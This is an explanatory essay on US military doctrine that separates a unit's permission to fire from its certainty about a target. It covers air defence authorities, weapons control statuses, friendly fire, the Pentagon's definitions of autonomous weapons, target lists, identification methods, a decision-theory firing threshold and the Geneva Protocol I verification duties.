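# Permission to engage and certainty of the target in autonomous weapons doctrine

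## The two questions asked before a weapon is fired

Before an armed force fires on something, it must answer two questions: does the unit have permission to engage, and is it sure enough of what it is shooting at? Suppose a radar operator in an air defence missile battery sees an unidentified contact on her screen. It has not replied to the coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, it matches no flight plan she holds, and it is heading for the airfield she defends. Her orders let her shoot down hostile aircraft, but she does not yet know whether this is one.

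A commander grants permission to engage, sets limits on it and can withdraw it by radio, so whether the operator has permission depends on the latest order from someone with the authority to give it. Certainty about the target depends on evidence, such as a transponder reply or a pilot's sighting, and an order cannot change what the contact is. Certainty also comes in degrees. The operator's identification confidence is the probability, given her evidence, that the contact is what she takes it to be. The firing threshold is the lowest identification confidence at which she may fire.

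"Separating authorization from identification confidence" is an analyst's description, not a term of military doctrine. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for air defence, describes three authorities, which are powers that a commander holds and can delegate. Identification authority is the power to label an unknown contact as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Commit authority is the power to order a unit to prepare to engage, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept, but it does not include permission to fire. Engagement authority is the power to decide that a unit may fire on a target. Even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the manual treats the engagement decision as "separate and unique".

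All three, including identification authority, are ways of dividing power among people. Identification authority is the right to label a radar track "hostile" using criteria that the overall commander has approved. Someone with full authority can still apply the wrong label, so the analyst's distinction is useful alongside the doctrinal one.

The two questions also meet in the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and within what limits a force may use weapons. Permission and evidence cannot substitute for each other, but these rules can change how much evidence is enough. When a unit cannot get physical or electronic proof of what a contact is, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell it to aim for whatever level of confidence the rules will support. A rule that limits permission can also affect certainty. For example, a ban on firing air-to-air missiles beyond visual range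 can force the pilot to get close enough to see the target.

Once a commander has fixed the threshold, a unit can be in one of four positions.

| Permission to engage? | Sure enough of the target? | Example | May the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A pilot with permission to engage enemy bombers sees one and recognises it | Yes |
| Yes | No | The radar operator may shoot down hostile aircraft, but her contact has no label | No; she looks for more evidence |
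| No | Yes | A crew recognises an enemy fighter on the far side of a border that its rules forbid it to fire across | No; the crew asks for permission or waits |
| No | No | A controller with commit authority only sends a fighter to look at an unknown contact | No |

Only the pilot in the first row may fire, but she is not required to. She might hold fire because the bomber is out of range or because a nearer one is more dangerous.

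Self-defence makes the table less rigid than it looks. US unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. If the enemy fighter beyond the border opens fire, the crew that recognised it can defend itself without waiting for someone to lift the ban. Self-defence also requires evidence of what the aircraft is doing, not only of what it is.

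The threshold can also change. In a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander may have to settle for weaker identification, and a higher risk of hitting friendly forces, so that nothing gets through. A new order could then allow the radar operator to fire at the same contact on the same evidence as before.

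### From detection to firing

*Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, divides an attack into four steps. First, a soldier or sensor detects something, which may be only a movement among trees or a blip on a screen. The second step is classification, which answers a series of increasingly specific questions: whether a warm blob in the thermal sight is a rock or a vehicle, whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks, who built a tank, and whether a foreign-built tank belongs to an ally or the enemy. Third, someone decides whether to attack. Finally, the crew aims and fires. Military writers often call the whole sequence the kill chain, and it can take a few seconds.

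Certainty about the target develops, or fails to develop, during classification, and permission bears on the decision that follows. Doctrine calls the link between them combat identification, the process of characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage.

The steps matter because in almost all of the friendly fire cases that the office reviewed, somebody deliberately decided to fire and was mistaken about the target. Very few cases came purely from mechanical failure, since modern munitions nearly always go where the crew aims them. In these cases of mistaken targeting, correct information reaching the shooter at any one of the steps could have stopped the attack.

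The best-known tool for supplying that information is identification friend or foe (IFF). The shooter's equipment sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the right answer. Despite its name, IFF identifies only friends. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a neutral aircraft, or a friend with a broken transponder. The radar operator's silent contact is therefore still unknown, and what she does next depends on her rules of engagement. *Avoiding Fratricide* explains that some forces in some circumstances presume an ambiguous target is friendly until they have proof that it is hostile, while others presume it is hostile until they have proof that it is friendly.

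Either presumption can cause harm, because a unit can mistake a friend or neutral for an enemy, or an enemy for a friend. Very strict precautions against mistaking friends or neutrals for enemies can leave more enemies free to attack, and past some point a force loses more people to enemy fire than the precautions save from friendly fire.

### Friendly fire and mistaken attacks on civilians

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces. It caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment did not think friendly fire was worse in absolute terms than in earlier wars, because total American deaths were very low and cases in earlier wars had been undercounted. American ground-attack aircraft also hit British armoured personnel carriers with missiles during the war, killing nine soldiers.

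Mistaken attacks on civilians, like friendly fire, come from a wrong belief about the target, but the belief is often wrong in a different way. In friendly fire, the shooter may correctly identify a tank or military truck but be wrong about whose it is. When civilians are attacked, the shooter has often mistaken a civilian vehicle or building for a military one. Friendly units can carry transponders, report their positions and keep to agreed routes. Civilians cannot take these measures, and even perfect identification of friendly vehicles would not rule out mistaken attacks on civilians. Their protection is target verification, the attacker's legal duty to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful.

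The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat permission to engage and certainty of the target as separate questions when they list the risks of automatic identification. Some ships and Patriot missile batteries have this function, which labels contacts with no person involved. It speeds up identification when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy aircraft being mistaken for a friendly one.

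### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support software

The Pentagon's definitions for US policy are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Other governments and campaigners use different ones. The Pentagon's definitions may soon change, because in June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The wording below is from the 2023 text.

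The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". The first version, from 2012, had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An old example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) writes that a sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on these weapons, stresses that it bans no type of autonomous weapon and does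 not require a "human in the loop", though officials often get this wrong. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On his account, a commander who authorises a mission before the weapon has found anything can meet that standard.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets they chose.

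The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the word "select". The directive defines target selection as the *identification* of a target, or of a specific group of targets, *for engagement*, which combines the radar operator's two questions in one act. Software may supply much of the identification for a semi-autonomous weapon, but a person still decides whether to fire on that particular target. With an autonomous weapon, people give permission in advance, and the software then determines whether the object it has detected is a target they intended.

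The directive's examples of a selected group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether something as broad as "any armored vehicle" could qualify. The directive's 2023 text is clearer than the article suggests, because it rules out general classes of target and even a specific model of tank. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive gives no rule for whether the drones may hunt the tanks down one at a time, or for how far a tank can stray and still belong to the group that the operator selected.

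It is also impossible to tell from the hardware alone whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius therefore works in practice as a semi-autonomous weapon, though a change of orders might be enough to make it an autonomous one.

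AI decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people but does not itself apply force. The directive does not define them, and it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that points out possible targets therefore falls under the directive when it is part of a weapon, but appears to fall outside it when it runs on a headquarters computer and feeds a list to officers who then order a strike by other means. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that plans and recommends military action would sit. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, proposes closing this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system.

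The boundary matters for the second question, how certain the target's identity is. An officer who approves a strike from such a list holds the permission to engage, but much of the evidence about what the target is may have come from the software.

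## How permission to engage is granted and limited

Permission to fire reaches an American unit through a chain of orders. The standing rules of engagement are at the top. The secretary of defence approves them, and they cover US operations abroad and the air and sea defence of the United States. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued them in June 2005, and the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still cites that version. Much of the text is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. Commanders lower down add rules for their own region or mission.

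The standing rules are permissive on weapons and tactics. A commander may use any lawful weapon unless it needs approval from higher up or a superior has restricted it. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers, gives the example of artillery fire at targets that no observer can see. If orders from above do not restrict such fire, a task force commander may still forbid subordinate units from using it, but must notify the secretary of defence of the tighter rule.

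### Attack by status and attack by conduct

A unit has much less choice about whom to fire at. It may fire on a person or force only on the basis of what they are or what they are doing.

Attack by status begins when an authorized person declares a force hostile. The force can be military, paramilitary, civilian or terrorist. US units may then attack its members even if they have done nothing threatening, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. Few people can make the declaration, and the Pentagon withheld the paragraph that lists them.

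Forces may attack a target because of its conduct only if it commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that it has designated for protection, or force used directly to obstruct a US mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of either kind. Under the standing rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders at any level may judge whether force is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time.

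Permission based on status requires different evidence from permission based on conduct. Suppose a patrol sees a man with a rifle beside a road. If he belongs to a declared hostile force, the patrol may shoot him even if he is not threatening anyone, but it has to establish that he belongs to that force. If nobody has declared his group hostile, membership gives the patrol no permission, and it has to judge from his behaviour whether he is about to attack. A patrol relying on status can mistake a farmer for a fighter, while one relying on conduct may know that he is a farmer and still misread what he is doing.

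Troops can sometimes elicit evidence of intent. At a well-planned checkpoint, signs, barriers, loudspeakers, laser pointers and warning shots give an approaching driver several chances to slow down, and *Rules of Engagement* treats the driver's response as a valuable clue. The clue is imperfect because a driver who doesn't understand the warnings may behave much like an attacker. Convoys and foot patrols have a harder time because they cannot arrange the road in this way.

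A US unit may fire to defend itself or other US forces nearby without asking permission, whatever limits apply to its mission. Only the president or the secretary of defence may authorise the defence of foreign forces or civilians, so an American battery crew that sees an aircraft attack an allied column might lack permission to fire.

Under the standing rules, troops acting in self-defence should give a warning and a chance to withdraw when time allows. They may use force only while the threat continues, and the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. A commander can also restrict individual soldiers' self-defence, though not the unit's, for instance by telling them to hold fire until they hear an order.

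According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), the standing rules' single standard for attack by conduct has led many people to mistake self-defence for the legal justification for using force in a war. In an armed conflict, the law also permits attacks on enemy fighters who are threatening nobody at that moment.

American and European soldiers who judge a threat the same way may still have different permission to fire. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base soldiers' self-defence on domestic law, which gives them less room to respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. Rules of engagement on hostile acts and hostile intent can partly make up for this, but in Afghanistan policy or tactical restrictions often kept soldiers from using those rules.

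### Identification, commit and engagement authority

Air defence has the most explicit system for passing down permission to engage. The joint force commander, who leads all the US forces in an operation, normally appoints an area air defence commander. That officer may divide the theatre into regions and sectors, each with its own commander. The fighters and missile batteries come below these commanders in the chain of command. In paragraph 13 of the planning chapter of their April 2017 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe how three authorities move along this chain.

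| Authority | What the holder may do | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Label a contact friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | The area air defence commander sets the policy, with the joint force commander's approval; tactical commanders apply it |
| Commit | Order a unit to prepare to engage | The area air defence commander, who may delegate it to regions and sectors |
| Engagement | Decide that a unit may fire | The joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander, who may delegate it further |

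A separate authority covers the interceptors that protect the United States itself from ballistic missiles, and it comes from the president.

Commanders usually delegate identification authority furthest down the chain of command, because the people watching the radar have the freshest evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the tactical commander who receives this authority must be able to assign labels such as "hostile" in real time. The joint force commander approves the criteria for each label and its meaning, and can change both along with the rules of engagement. A "hostile" label on a radar screen therefore depends partly on evidence about the aircraft and partly on the rules in force that day. It differs from a declared hostile force, which is a decision about a whole organisation.

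Commit authority does not imply engagement authority, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite the risk of escalation as the reason. As a conflict develops, the joint force commander may let sectors commit forces while keeping engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior command does not widen the war by accident. The separation also has a practical reason, since a controller can call back a fighter, whose pilot may get close enough to see what the contact is, while a missile may be impossible to call back.

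The manual does not explain why the engagement decision stays separate even when one unit holds both authorities. The likely reason is that a sector commander can sensibly commit a fighter on thin evidence, partly to gather more, and if that decision also settled whether to fire, the same thin evidence would justify the shot. Separating the decisions requires the commander to decide again with whatever the pilot has reported since. This is a weaker protection than a second person's approval, because it depends on the same commander actually reconsidering, perhaps with only seconds to spare.

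The level of command that can authorize an engagement depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may engage ballistic missiles, but authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or above. Ballistic missiles leave little time to request permission, and one falling towards a base is unlikely to be friendly, whereas an aircraft might well be.

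Drones fit this pattern badly because many small friendly ones carry no IFF equipment and look similar or identical to the enemy's. The units with the least help in telling them apart may therefore hold the authority to shoot them down. The Joint Chiefs' answer is to write specific procedures for keeping friendly drones out of the way. The Air Force also wants base commanders to be able to defend their bases. In its advisory's example, a base commander receives authority through the order that governs the surrounding airspace and may use the base's own weapons inside a marked zone.

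Poor identification can also move the authority to engage to a higher level of command. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, when the means of combat identification are limited, the lowest tactical level with engagement authority may be the control and reporting centre, a ground radar and control station directly under the air operations centre. Here uncertainty about targets changes who may decide to engage rather than how much evidence a unit needs.

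For some ground-based and ship-based weapons, commanders also choose how closely to supervise each shot:

- Under centralised control, a battery must ask a higher level for permission to engage each contact. This is the normal method against aircraft, and its purpose is to avoid hitting friendly ones.
- Under decentralised control, the higher level watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to stop two batteries from firing at the same aircraft or to protect a friendly one.
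- In autonomous operations, a battery has lost all contact with its headquarters. Its commander takes full responsibility for firing, under the last rules and orders received. The word has nothing to do with autonomous weapons here, since people still make the decisions.

When a battery loses radio contact with its superiors and begins autonomous operations, doctrine allows it to keep engaging targets. Its commander continues to act on permission that a superior can no longer update or withdraw, and has less outside information about which contacts are friendly.

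The 2017 edition of the joint manual is no longer the newest, but it is the latest whose text is public. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a new edition dated 6 April 2023. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, links to what appears to be an amended version of that edition, but opening the link requires a military access card. From what is known, the new edition seems similar to the 2017 one, though paragraph 13 itself may have changed. The Air Force took only small wording changes from the new edition, such as replacing "attaining" with "achieving" in the definition of combat identification, and its April 2025 advisory, which is not authoritative, still lists identification, commit and engagement authorities.

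### Weapons free, tight and hold

Engagement authority is the authority to decide to fire. Air defence units must also follow the weapons control status, a standing order that specifies what they must know about a contact before firing. The area air defence commander sets this status and can delegate that power. Different statuses can apply at the same time to different weapons and blocks of airspace, and to ballistic missiles and aircraft.

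Under *weapons hold*, the most restrictive status, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. Under *weapons free*, they may fire on any target "not positively identified as friendly" under those rules. The table shows how each status applies to the four labels, leaving aside self-defence and direct orders to fire.

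| Label on the contact | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Neutral | No | No | The status alone does not forbid it, but other rules and the law of war still protect neutral and civilian aircraft |
| Friendly | No | No | No |

When a commander moves from weapons tight to weapons free, the important change is in the row for unknown contacts. An operator who could fire only on contacts shown to be hostile may now fire on any contact not shown to be friendly. The radar operator has no proof that her silent contact is an enemy or a friend, so she may fire on it under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

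Suppose an air defense commander's battery is tracking 100 aircraft. Seventy have given a valid friendly reply, ten meet the criteria for hostile, and twenty are unknown. Under weapons tight she may fire only on the ten hostile aircraft, and a change to weapons free lets her fire on the twenty unknown ones as well. If five of those twenty are friendly aircraft with broken transponders, the change exposes them to her fire even though the evidence about them is the same.

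Weapons control status permits a unit to fire only at targets that meet an identification condition, so a commander who changes the status changes the firing threshold. The order doesn't state that threshold as a probability. The order's effect depends on what share of unknown contacts are enemies, which can differ greatly between a front line with few friendly flights and a crowded corridor used by returning bombers.

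The word "positively" also matters, because a friendly pilot with a dead transponder may follow the agreed route and height exactly and still not be positively identified. Her safety under weapons free then depends on whether the rules of engagement accept her route as sufficient proof that she is friendly.

Another exception, under both weapons free and weapons tight, normally allows any unit directly threatened by a missile to engage it, whether "friend or foe". A friendly missile about to hit a ship is as dangerous to the crew as an enemy one, so they should respond the same way whoever launched it.

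The weapons control status does not replace the other controls, so a battery under centralised control still has to request permission for each contact, even when the status is free. An air defence warning does not give permission to fire. Commanders use white, yellow and red warnings to signal that an attack is improbable, probable, or imminent or in progress. A move to red is a reason to reconsider the weapons control status, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff it should not change the status automatically. Even when an attack is certain, the identity of a particular aircraft may still be unknown.

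Commanders can also intervene in a single engagement through fire control orders. "Engage" directs or authorises a unit to fire on a designated target. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those missiles as well, if the weapon allows it. It is easily confused with weapons hold, a standing restriction that does not stop missiles already in the air.

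### Planned strikes and target lists

An air defence crew usually gets permission to fire on a kind of contact before it knows which contacts will appear. In a planned strike, officers choose and approve a particular target, sometimes days before an aircraft takes off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a separate manual for this work, *Joint Targeting*.

Intelligence staff start by building a file on a possible target that records what it is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and why an attack would help. Two checks follow, and they roughly match the two questions in air defence. Target vetting examines whether the intelligence behind the file is accurate. A building can fail vetting because its file is poor, even if it would be a lawful target were the file correct. Target validation examines whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of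 war and the rules of engagement. A well-documented building can fail this second check because it is a hospital.

Targets that pass go on one of two lists. The joint target list holds valid targets with no special restrictions. The restricted target list holds valid targets that a commander has limited in some way, perhaps by forbidding attacks in daytime, ruling out certain weapons or requiring a superior's approval. A bridge might be restricted because friendly troops expect to need it the following week. The joint force commander approves a prioritised list of available targets for attack, and planners match aircraft and weapons to it.

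A no-strike list records places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. A place can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but someone with the authority must then decide to take it off the list. The list can protect only the places that staff have entered with the correct location. A clinic that opened last month may be missing, but that doesn't make it a lawful target.

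Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike on a particular target. The joint force commander can keep or delegate it, as with engagement authority, its counterpart in air defence. The level of command that holds it often depends on how sensitive the target is and how much civilian harm the staff expect. For example, a brigade commander might be able to approve an attack on an isolated mortar team but would need a general's approval if the team were beside an apartment block.

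The U.S. Air Force recommends keeping some armed aircraft in the air for fleeting targets, such as mobile missile launchers, that cannot wait for the planning cycle. These aircraft also have a planned target to attack if no call comes. Strikes on fleeting targets have to be approved within minutes. In a passage that the Air Force reprints, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth describes approval delays in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002. New communications had cut some links between sensors and weapons from hours to minutes, but so many people took part in approving targets that the whole process took longer, and some moving targets escaped. His account is good evidence that distant approval slows strikes, but it does not show whether the extra reviewers prevented mistaken strikes, which would have to be weighed against the targets that escaped.

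Whether approval takes days or minutes, the officer with target engagement authority approves an attack on a described target, such as "the command post in the two-storey building at these coordinates" or "the white truck carrying the missile crew". The aircrew must then find the target that fits the description. There may be three two-storey buildings on the street, or a second white truck may have joined the road while the first was behind a hill. The approval covers only the intended target, so someone must still confirm that the crew is aiming at the right building or truck.

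The description can also go out of date. The enemy may have left the command post overnight, and a family may have moved back in. The crew could correctly find the building described in the file and still attack something that is no longer a lawful target, so somebody has to check the building's current use as well as its position. If the bomb is guided to coordinates, the crew may never see the building. Confirmation then depends on whoever matched the coordinates to the building and whoever last checked who was inside.

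## How a target is identified, and how sure is sure enough

An aircrew looking for one white truck among several and a radar operator watching a silent contact both have to identify an object from limited evidence. Air defence doctrine has the most explicit account of how to do this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe two kinds of method: positive identification, which relies on evidence about the object itself, and procedural identification, which relies on whether the object obeys the airspace rules.

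### Positive identification

Evidence about an aircraft can come from a pilot's sighting, a valid IFF reply, the airfield it took off from or the signals it emits. Some sensors can also recognise its type without its cooperation. Friendly units can report their positions automatically or by voice over a secure radio, so that a controller can match each report to a radar contact.

"Positive" means that some evidence is present, not that the identification is certain. The radar operator's silent contact has given her no positive evidence either way. She might be able to identify it positively as hostile if it switched on a type of radar that only the enemy uses.

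Eyesight is the oldest way to identify a target, and it is still unreliable. Many weapons now reach further than anyone can see clearly, and *Avoiding Fratricide* warns that even trained observers make mistakes in combat that look egregious afterwards. Correctly recognising the type of a vehicle or aircraft doesn't always show whose it is, because both sides may use the same type. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France.

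Point of origin sounds more secure, since few people would argue about an aircraft that a radar plane has watched take off from an enemy airfield, but the aircraft is difficult to follow afterwards, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*. When it flies close to a friendly aircraft, radar may show the two as one contact, and radar may lose an aircraft altogether behind mountains. Once two contacts appear again, the operator has to guess which one came from the enemy airfield.

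Methods that need the target's help also depend on what friendly units carry and know. Question-and-answer systems such as IFF become useful only when nearly every friendly vehicle or aircraft in the area carries the equipment, and allies often bring a different kind. Position reports are reliable only if the unit knows where it is. In the Second World War, artillery observers often described a target's position correctly relative to their own but gave the wrong map position for themselves, so the shells landed in the wrong place.

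### Procedural identification

Under procedural identification, an operator assumes an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules for that airspace. If it breaks them, and nobody has positively identified it, she may assume it is hostile. The rules separate aircraft by place, height, heading, time or manoeuvre. For instance, bombers returning from a raid might have to fly south through a narrow corridor, at a set height, between 06:00 and 06:30.

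This method tests whether a pilot knows the rules and can follow them, which is only indirect evidence of whose side she is on. A friendly bomber with a damaged engine may reach the corridor ten minutes late and too low. Another crew may have missed the latest airspace order, which commanders can reissue often when the fighting is fast. Both aircraft would look hostile. An enemy pilot who works out where the corridor runs can fly down it and look friendly, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to allow for this.

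Crews who aim guns by eye may also be unable to tell when the rules are being broken, because they often cannot tell where a corridor's edge is. The Joint Chiefs therefore advise planners to run friendly corridors beyond the range of such weapons where possible.

Ground troops make similar inferences without calling them procedural identification. During the Gulf War, American forces mistook some lost American armoured personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the carriers were driving across the general direction of the advance.

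### Formations and automatic identification

An operator who has identified one aircraft can apply its label to others flying with it. The Joint Chiefs call this formation assessment, or informally "guilt by association", and class it as a procedural method even when the first label came from positive evidence. It saves time, but one mistake can mislabel a whole group. A friendly fighter chasing an enemy may be close behind it on the same course and so be labelled hostile, while an enemy who joins returning friendly bombers may be labelled friendly.

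The Joint Chiefs accept that formation assessment raises both risks, and they advise care in deciding how close together aircraft must fly to count as a formation. Requiring closer spacing would exclude some aircraft that are nearby only by chance, but an aircraft pursuing another might still fly close enough to be counted.

Formation tracking, a similar-sounding display method, uses one symbol on a shared screen to represent several aircraft, with a number showing how many there are or might be. The aircraft must keep a steady distance, speed and course relative to one another. If one leaves the formation, the symbol no longer describes the group correctly.

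Automatic identification software applies the identification rules to whatever the sensors supply, so it adds no new kind of evidence. A badly written rule or a missing friendly code could cause the dangers that the Joint Chiefs list, from friendly fire to accidentally protecting the enemy. A faulty rule would mislabel every aircraft that fits it until somebody notices, rather than the single aircraft a tired operator might get wrong.

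### The identification matrix

The identification matrix combines these methods into a logic tree, which gives each contact a label and which operators keep applying for as long as they track it. The actual branches depend on the operation. A simplified version might run as follows:

1. If there is positive evidence that the contact is friendly, label it friendly.
2. If there is positive evidence that it is an enemy, label it hostile.
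3. If there is neither, but it is following the airspace rules, label it friendly for now.
4. If it is breaking the rules, label it hostile or unknown, depending on the criteria that the commander has approved.

The radar operator's contact would reach the last step, where no further evidence is available and the label depends on the commander's criteria. The order of the questions also matters. If the question about the corridor came before the one about enemy radar signals, an enemy flying down the corridor would be mistaken for a friend.

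A matrix can also lose information. "Hostile" might mean that a pilot saw enemy markings or that the contact missed a turn. An officer who sees only the label cannot tell which, and may treat weak evidence as strong.

### Calculating the firing threshold

The Joint Chiefs say combat identification lets a commander balance confidence in an identification against the risk of misidentification. They give no formula for this balance, but elementary decision theory provides one.

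Suppose that a contact must be either hostile or friendly, and that the operator must fire now or let it pass. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friend, and *M* the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing does harm only if the contact is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding fire does harm only if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Firing has the lower expected cost when

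(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. It depends on the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors, not on the evidence, which affects only *p*. The table applies the threshold to the same contact, 60 percent likely to be hostile, on a quiet day and during a mass attack.

| | Quiet day: *F* is nine times *M* | Mass attack: *M* is four times *F* |
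|---|---|---|
| Costs in arbitrary units | *F* = 9, *M* = 1 | *F* = 1, *M* = 4 |
| Firing threshold | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Expected cost of firing | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Expected cost of holding fire | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Cheaper choice | Hold fire | Fire |

The operator has the same information about the contact in both columns, but the decision reverses. The second column shows why, during a mass attack, the Joint Chiefs accept weaker identification to stop a "leaker", an attacker that gets through to its target.

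With a threshold of 0.2, firing can be the better choice under the formula even when most of the aircraft are friendly. Suppose that 100 aircraft each have a 25 percent chance of being hostile. Firing at all of them would hit about 75 friendly aircraft, a loss of 75 units. Letting them all pass would admit about 25 attackers, a loss of 100 units. A commander who finds firing unacceptable in this case has probably set *F* too low.

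A missile that hits only half the time doesn't change the threshold, because it halves both the harm from shooting at friends and the benefit of shooting at enemies. Other defences further back raise the threshold, because they reduce the expected harm from letting an attacker past. If *F* and *M* are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If later defences would stop four out of five attackers, the expected harm from letting one past falls to a fifth of *M*, and the threshold rises to about 0.83.

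The same reasoning explains two opposite rules in *Avoiding Fratricide*. Because an aircraft carrier is so valuable, the US Navy assumed during hostilities that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove that it was friendly or at least not a threat. NATO's fighters, defending a large area of Europe in the Cold War, would have assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was not. Shooting down a friend would have been equally bad in both places, but one missed attacker would have done less damage in Europe, because NATO had several layers of missiles and fighters behind the first fighters and its ground units were spread out.

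The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If a fighter can reach the contact in two minutes and the missile battery has five minutes left to fire, sending the fighter may be better than firing or letting the contact pass. The threshold matters most at the last moment when a shot is still possible.

Nobody can measure *F* and *M* precisely, since they include lives, the course of a battle and perhaps the start of a wider war. The formula is mainly useful for working backwards from a required confidence level to the priorities it implies. A commander who demands 90 percent confidence is treating a friendly loss as nine times as bad as a missed attacker, and her staff can ask whether she intends that ratio.

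### What the law requires when the target may be civilian

Where civilians may be the victims, a commander is not free to choose any threshold. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which 177 states had ratified by 2023, though not the United States. Three of its provisions deal with uncertainty about a target:

- Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one.
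- Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a house, school, place of worship or similar object is in military use must presume that it is not.
- Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and that the protocol does not forbid attacking them.

The law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023) that Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, which excludes many transport and communications facilities. It also applies only to doubt about an object's use, not to doubt about whether its location makes it a military objective.

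Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that what is about to be hit is what the information describes. For a suspected command post, staff might collect reports of officers entering a building, check that the reports are recent and do not all come from one informant, decide whether the building's use makes it a military objective, and make sure that the coordinates are for that building and not a neighbouring house.

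Verification concerns a particular object. Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but, as Sari notes, that does not show that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. The duty to verify continues until the attack, which raises a separate difficulty for weapons that find their targets after launch.

An attacker can meet this duty and still hit the wrong target. The diplomats who negotiated the protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. They instead required attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, which include the danger to troops who might have to go and look.

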